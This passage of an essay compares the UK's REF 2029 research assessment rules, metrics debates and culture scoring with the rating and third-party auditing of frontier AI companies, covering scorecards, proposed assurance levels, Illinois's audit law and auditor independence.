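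Universities that submitted 150 researchers or fewer spent an average of £14,000 per researcher on the exercise, while the largest spent £4,000. Of the institutions asked, 21 per cent rated the exercise good value for money, 58 per cent moderate and 21 per cent low. It still looks cheap compared with competitions for project grants, which use up around 12 per cent of the money they distribute.

### Papers without people

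For REF 2029, the funders have almost separated the outputs a department submits from the individual staff it employs. The department must submit 2.5 outputs per staff member, based on staff numbers from national employment records, averaged over time. It can submit any eligible work to which the university has a "substantive link". REF 2029 (2025) defines this as employing an author for at least a year, at a fifth of full time or more, in a job that includes research. The employment must cover the date of publication or fall within the two years before it, or five years for long projects.

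A university that hires a professor in 2028 therefore can't claim an article the professor published elsewhere in 2025. The exception is books and other long projects, which a new employer can claim if it hires the author within five years of publication. The funders added this exception to keep universities interested in slow research, but it means a historian with a successful book is still worth recruiting before the deadline.

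The new rules also drop the minimum of one output per person, to reduce pressure on individuals. This brings back some of the old selectivity. Take the imaginary department of six strong researchers and four weaker ones, whose best submission under the 2021 rules averaged 3.3 stars and earned 22.8 funding units. In 2029 it could submit all 24 outputs from the strong six, half of them four-star and half three-star, and just one two-star output from the others:

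average = (12 × 4 + 12 × 3 + 1 × 2) ÷ 25 = 3.4

funding units = (4 × 12 + 1 × 12) ÷ 25 × 10 = 24

Three of the ten researchers would contribute nothing to the score, although the department would still receive funding for them. To discourage this, the funders expect no more than five outputs from any one person and ask each department to explain how well its selection represents its research. Panels will read the explanation but won't score it directly. Wonkhe has also warned that averaging staff numbers could encourage universities to return fewer researchers.

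These rules took more than three years to settle. The funders published their first decisions in June 2023, and the science minister, Patrick Vallance, paused the exercise in September 2025. When it resumed that December, REF 2029 restored the recommended maximum of five outputs, removed some of the written statements, and dropped the requirement that research behind an impact case study reach two-star quality. The final guidance followed on 11 November 2026, with criteria that all four main panels share for the first time (REF 2029, 2026).

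The funders hope their changes will save nearly £100 million, but Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, thinks any reduction in the burden may be relatively marginal. The two main documents run to about 531 pages.

### Judgement informed by numbers

Peer review is so expensive that funders keep asking whether citation counts could replace it. *The Metric Tide* (Wilsdon and colleagues, 2015), a review for the English funding council, compared panel scores for nearly 150,000 outputs in REF 2014 with 15 indicators. None of the indicators matched the panels' judgements closely enough to replace peer review.

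Traag and Waltman (2019) objected that funding depends on the results of whole departments, where errors on individual papers partly cancel out. At that level, they found that citations agreed much better with panel grades in a few fields, such as physics and clinical medicine. But researchers had no reason to chase citations for the REF's sake. If citations had decided the grades, researchers would have had the same incentive as Italian professors, who began citing themselves more once promotion depended on citations.

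Several groups have drawn up principles for using numbers more carefully. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which journal editors and publishers drafted in 2012, tells institutions not to judge a paper or a scientist by a journal's impact factor. The Leiden Manifesto (Hicks, Wouters and colleagues, 2015) sets out ten principles, including using numbers to support expert judgement, letting people check the data about themselves, and updating indicators regularly. It also recommends several indicators, since a single one invites gaming. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) goes further and asks its members to commit to reform and publish plans for it. Its 2022 agreement makes peer review central and rejects the use of university rankings to assess researchers.

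It is hard to say how much effect these principles have had. Signing takes little effort, and a hiring committee that has officially renounced impact factors can still be impressed by a famous journal. The REF follows most of the advice. Roberts reports that in 2029 the science panels and only one subject panel in the social sciences will use citation data, while none in the arts and humanities will. But relying on experts brings back the problems of expert judgement, including its cost and, as in economics, the possibility that a panel prefers its own kind of work.

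### Trying to score research culture

A department could do well in earlier exercises while treating its junior staff badly. In 2023 the funders proposed basing a quarter of the total score on "People, Culture and Environment", which covered areas such as employment conditions and leadership. They wanted a short questionnaire about demonstrable outcomes, so that universities couldn't score well through polished writing.

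In a pilot, 40 institutions prepared 115 departmental submissions. Stroobants and Theunissen (*In the final REF guidance, the devil is not in the detail*, 2026) say the pilot demonstrated that assessors can meaningfully judge culture. They stress that it examined whether a policy had helped anyone and what the university had learned from it, as well as whether the policy existed. Theunissen works for Vitae, which helped lead the project that developed the indicators, so this view is not independent.

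Critics thought the idea was too vague. Nigel Thrift, a former head of Warwick University, called it an "amorphous entity" and doubted that written accounts were a reliable basis for judgement. After the pause, the funders cut the weight to 20 per cent and renamed the element "Strategy, People and Research Environment".

The result is less clearly defined than the original plan. According to *Does the final shape of REF 2029 answer its culture critics?* (Haldane, 2026), the university and each department will write statements of 10,000 words, and the university's statement will supply 60 per cent of the score. They must support their claims with indicators, but they can choose from a long list that includes contract types, staff surveys and data on bullying, or use others. A university can therefore lead with whichever indicators favour it, such as a staff survey if its staff are happy but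 on insecure contracts, or contract data if they are miserable but permanent.

Specialist institutions that submit in only one subject will have to write both statements too. The funders had considered letting them combine the two, but Times Higher Education's *REF 2029* (2026) reports that they scrapped the plan.

Stroobants and Theunissen are more worried about the definitions of each grade. The templates ask universities to report failures as well as successes and to explain what they learned. But the top grade goes to an approach "conducive to producing research of world-leading quality", a definition that barely mentions learning. Stroobants and Theunissen expect universities to "optimise for what they believe assessors will reward", so universities may leave out an honest account of a failed mentoring scheme. Nobody will know how the panels treat such accounts until the results come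 out in December 2029.

### Two countries that stopped

Australia replaced its publication counts with Excellence in Research for Australia, which rated each university's research by field from 2010. By 2018 about nine in ten of the units it assessed were rated at or above "world standard", which left little room to distinguish between them. In 2022 the education minister, Jason Clare, cancelled the next round because of the workload for universities, and asked for a plan to develop a more data-driven approach.

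A government-commissioned review led by Margaret Sheil then recommended in 2023 that Australia abandon the exercise. It also advised against a cheaper replacement based only on metrics, because metrics can be biased or misleading without experts to interpret them.

New Zealand graded individual researchers on portfolios of their work. Its government cancelled the round planned for 2026 while it reviewed university funding, and later chose a simpler fund that would not require portfolios. Cost and paperwork were among the main complaints there too.

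Gaming by universities was not the main reason either government stopped its assessment. Raters of AI companies should probably also take the burden of being assessed seriously, because companies can refuse to help, and more of them did so in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

### Which models count

The closest AI equivalent to submitting all researchers would be to assess every significant model, but the Future of Life Institute's benchmark scores left out Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and Meta's Muse Spark.

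A rater can't test a model it can't use, but it could ask each company for a statement like the REF's statement on representation. The company would list its significant models, including those that only its staff use, and explain why any of them had no results. The scorecard could then show the weakest result beside the average, because an attacker will look for the weakest model.

The rule's effect would depend on what counted as "significant". A company could evade the rule by calling a powerful model an experiment, or by splitting it into versions that each fell below the threshold, much as some British universities changed people's contracts. A definition based on what a model can do would be harder to evade than one based on its label, though somebody would have to test the model to apply it.

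### Changing the criteria in public

When the funders change REF 2029's rules, they publish the old and new wording side by side with the date, so readers can see exactly what changed. The log from REF 2029 (2025) shows that the weight for culture fell from 25 to 20 per cent and that a statement replaced the "structured questionnaire". The log doesn't include reasons, and the funders had not yet added the November 2026 changes when they released the final guidance.

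A log like this would help readers of AI companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic already keeps one. When xAI removed capability levels from its framework, outsiders noticed only because they had kept the draft.

Raters also need to log changes to their indicators. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition of its scorecard and added two, both on current harms. If a company had earned a B on each of the seven older indicators in that domain and an F on both new ones, and reviewers weighted them equally, its domain score would have fallen from 3.0 to 2.33. That would have lowered its overall score by 0.11, nearly four times the fall that took OpenAI below a C+. A rater could keep readers from mistaking such a fall for worse performance by publishing a second score that used only the old indicators.

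Raters may also want to change indicators so that companies can't prepare for a known test. Suppose a rater has ten equally useful safety tests and secretly picks five for each edition. Tuning a model for one test would raise its score only half the time, while making the model safer in general would help whichever tests came up. The ranking would be fair because every company would face the same five tests, but a change in score between editions might come only from the choice of tests. The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators largely stable for this reason. A sensible compromise would be to keep some tests fixed for measuring trends and rotate the rest.

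### Several grades instead of one

REF profiles and the Future of Life Institute's domain grades are more informative than a single overall score. In July 2026, xAI and DeepSeek each received an F overall, but their domain grades differed. xAI got a D for its safety framework and an F for current harms, while DeepSeek got an F for its framework and a D- for current harms. Someone choosing a model for a school would care more about the grade for current harms.

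Publishing a profile doesn't ensure that people use it. Newspapers averaged REF profiles to rank departments, and they would probably do the same with AI companies' profiles if the institute dropped its overall grade. The institute might still do well to drop it, because readers could then at least see that someone else had calculated the average.

### Asking who knows whom

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute also asks companies about their ties to outside evaluators. This matters because companies choose many of these evaluators and pay some of them.

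REF panel members can't judge their own university, and the 2029 criteria devote an annex to conflicts of interest, but those rules may not be enough. *Determinants of quality of research environment* (Pinar and Unlu, 2020) found that universities with panel members received higher environment scores in 2014, even after allowing for the quantitative factors that panels considered. This could be due to favouritism, but it could also be that the best universities supply the most panel members, or that members learn what a good submission looks like and tell their colleagues.

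Disclosure wouldn't remove the last advantage, which resembles the help SaferAI gave G42 with its framework, but it would let readers decide how much to discount the score. Banning everyone with ties would leave very few people who understood the technology well enough to judge it.

### What an auditor would see

Most of these repairs still leave a rater dependent on what a company chooses to reveal. A third-party audit would let outsiders examine private information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal. Auditors would interview staff and examine the inside of models, training processes, governance records, and records of how the company divides its computing power. To protect secrets, a company could show some material to only a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

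The auditors would check whether a company's claims were true and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Because they would look at the whole company, they could examine models that only employees use, and the security spending that scorecard writers can't see.

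A scorecard can rank a company that follows 60 safety practices below one that follows 40 if the second has publicly described more practices. A competent auditor would find 60 practices at the first company and 40 at the second, so neither would gain much by describing its practices better.

Audits differ in how much they can establish, so Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels".

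| Level | What it offers | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | Now, as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | A view of company-wide risks, with more private information and less trust in the company's statements | Soon, for the leading companies |
| 3 | A deeper examination that takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
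| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Level 1 is the best anyone does today. So even after a good audit in the next few years, the company might still have deceived the auditor about something important. Readers could at least learn this from the labels, which they couldn't from a plain "pass".

An AI company can change its models within days, so Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. Safety culture and other things that change slowly would be reviewed periodically. A new model or a serious incident would trigger another check, and whatever changes fastest would be monitored automatically.

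Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that test AI models and could gain business from it, such as METR and Apollo Research. Robert Trager, another co-author, sits on the Future of Life Institute's review panel, and two more work for SaferAI. The same small group is designing, running and recommending much of the scrutiny, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### The Illinois audits

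Companies can ignore a scorecard's survey. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, removes this weakness by requiring annual audits of large developers from 2028.

Yearly audits are slow by the industry's standards. Anthropic changed its safety framework five times in 2026, so an auditor who finished in January would have examined a policy that the company replaced in February. The audits will be most useful for things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, and least useful for judging the newest model.

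The standard used in an audit matters as much as the audit schedule. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework can easily pass a company that promised very little. If the auditor can also compare the company with its competitors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, they could point out that the framework was weak.

### Who would do the auditing

If companies choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who finds serious problems may lose the next contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report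 falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution.

This is strong evidence that the way auditors are hired and paid affects what they report. It applies less well to AI, because a second inspector can measure smoke again, whereas two experts may honestly disagree about whether a company has the risk of sabotage under control. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In the meantime, they recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and requiring waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want an official body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

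Waiting periods would worsen the shortage of qualified assessors, because few people understand these systems well and many of them learned at the companies. REF 2021 had about 900 academics to judge 157 institutions. AI auditing has far fewer companies to cover but needs a rarer mix of skills, including machine learning, security and governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing firms team up or subcontract, and that a new accreditation scheme certify specialists. They also warn against expanding auditing so fast that quality suffers.

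The largest developers can probably afford an audit most easily. But universities' own preparation made up about nine-tenths of the cost of REF 2021, so an audit's fee may be much less than the cost of the staff time it requires. At an AI company, some of that time would come from people who would otherwise be making the models safer. The burden would be heaviest for small developers, as it was for small universities, which is a good reason to start with large ones.

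Audits, too, can become something to pass, and better funding can't solve that problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise" and say that auditors must protect their criteria against gaming. Goodhart's law applies to the auditors' checklist as well. If a company knows that an auditor will look for a signed risk assessment before every release, it will produce one, and after a few years its staff may be very good at producing them.

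Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests and widen an investigation when something looks wrong. That makes an audit harder to prepare for, but also makes results harder to compare and gives a company more grounds to call a bad result unfair. They would therefore let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. An auditor could keep the basic checklist and spend part of each visit on something the company doesn't expect, such as asking three engineers separately what happened the last time someone tried to delay a launch.
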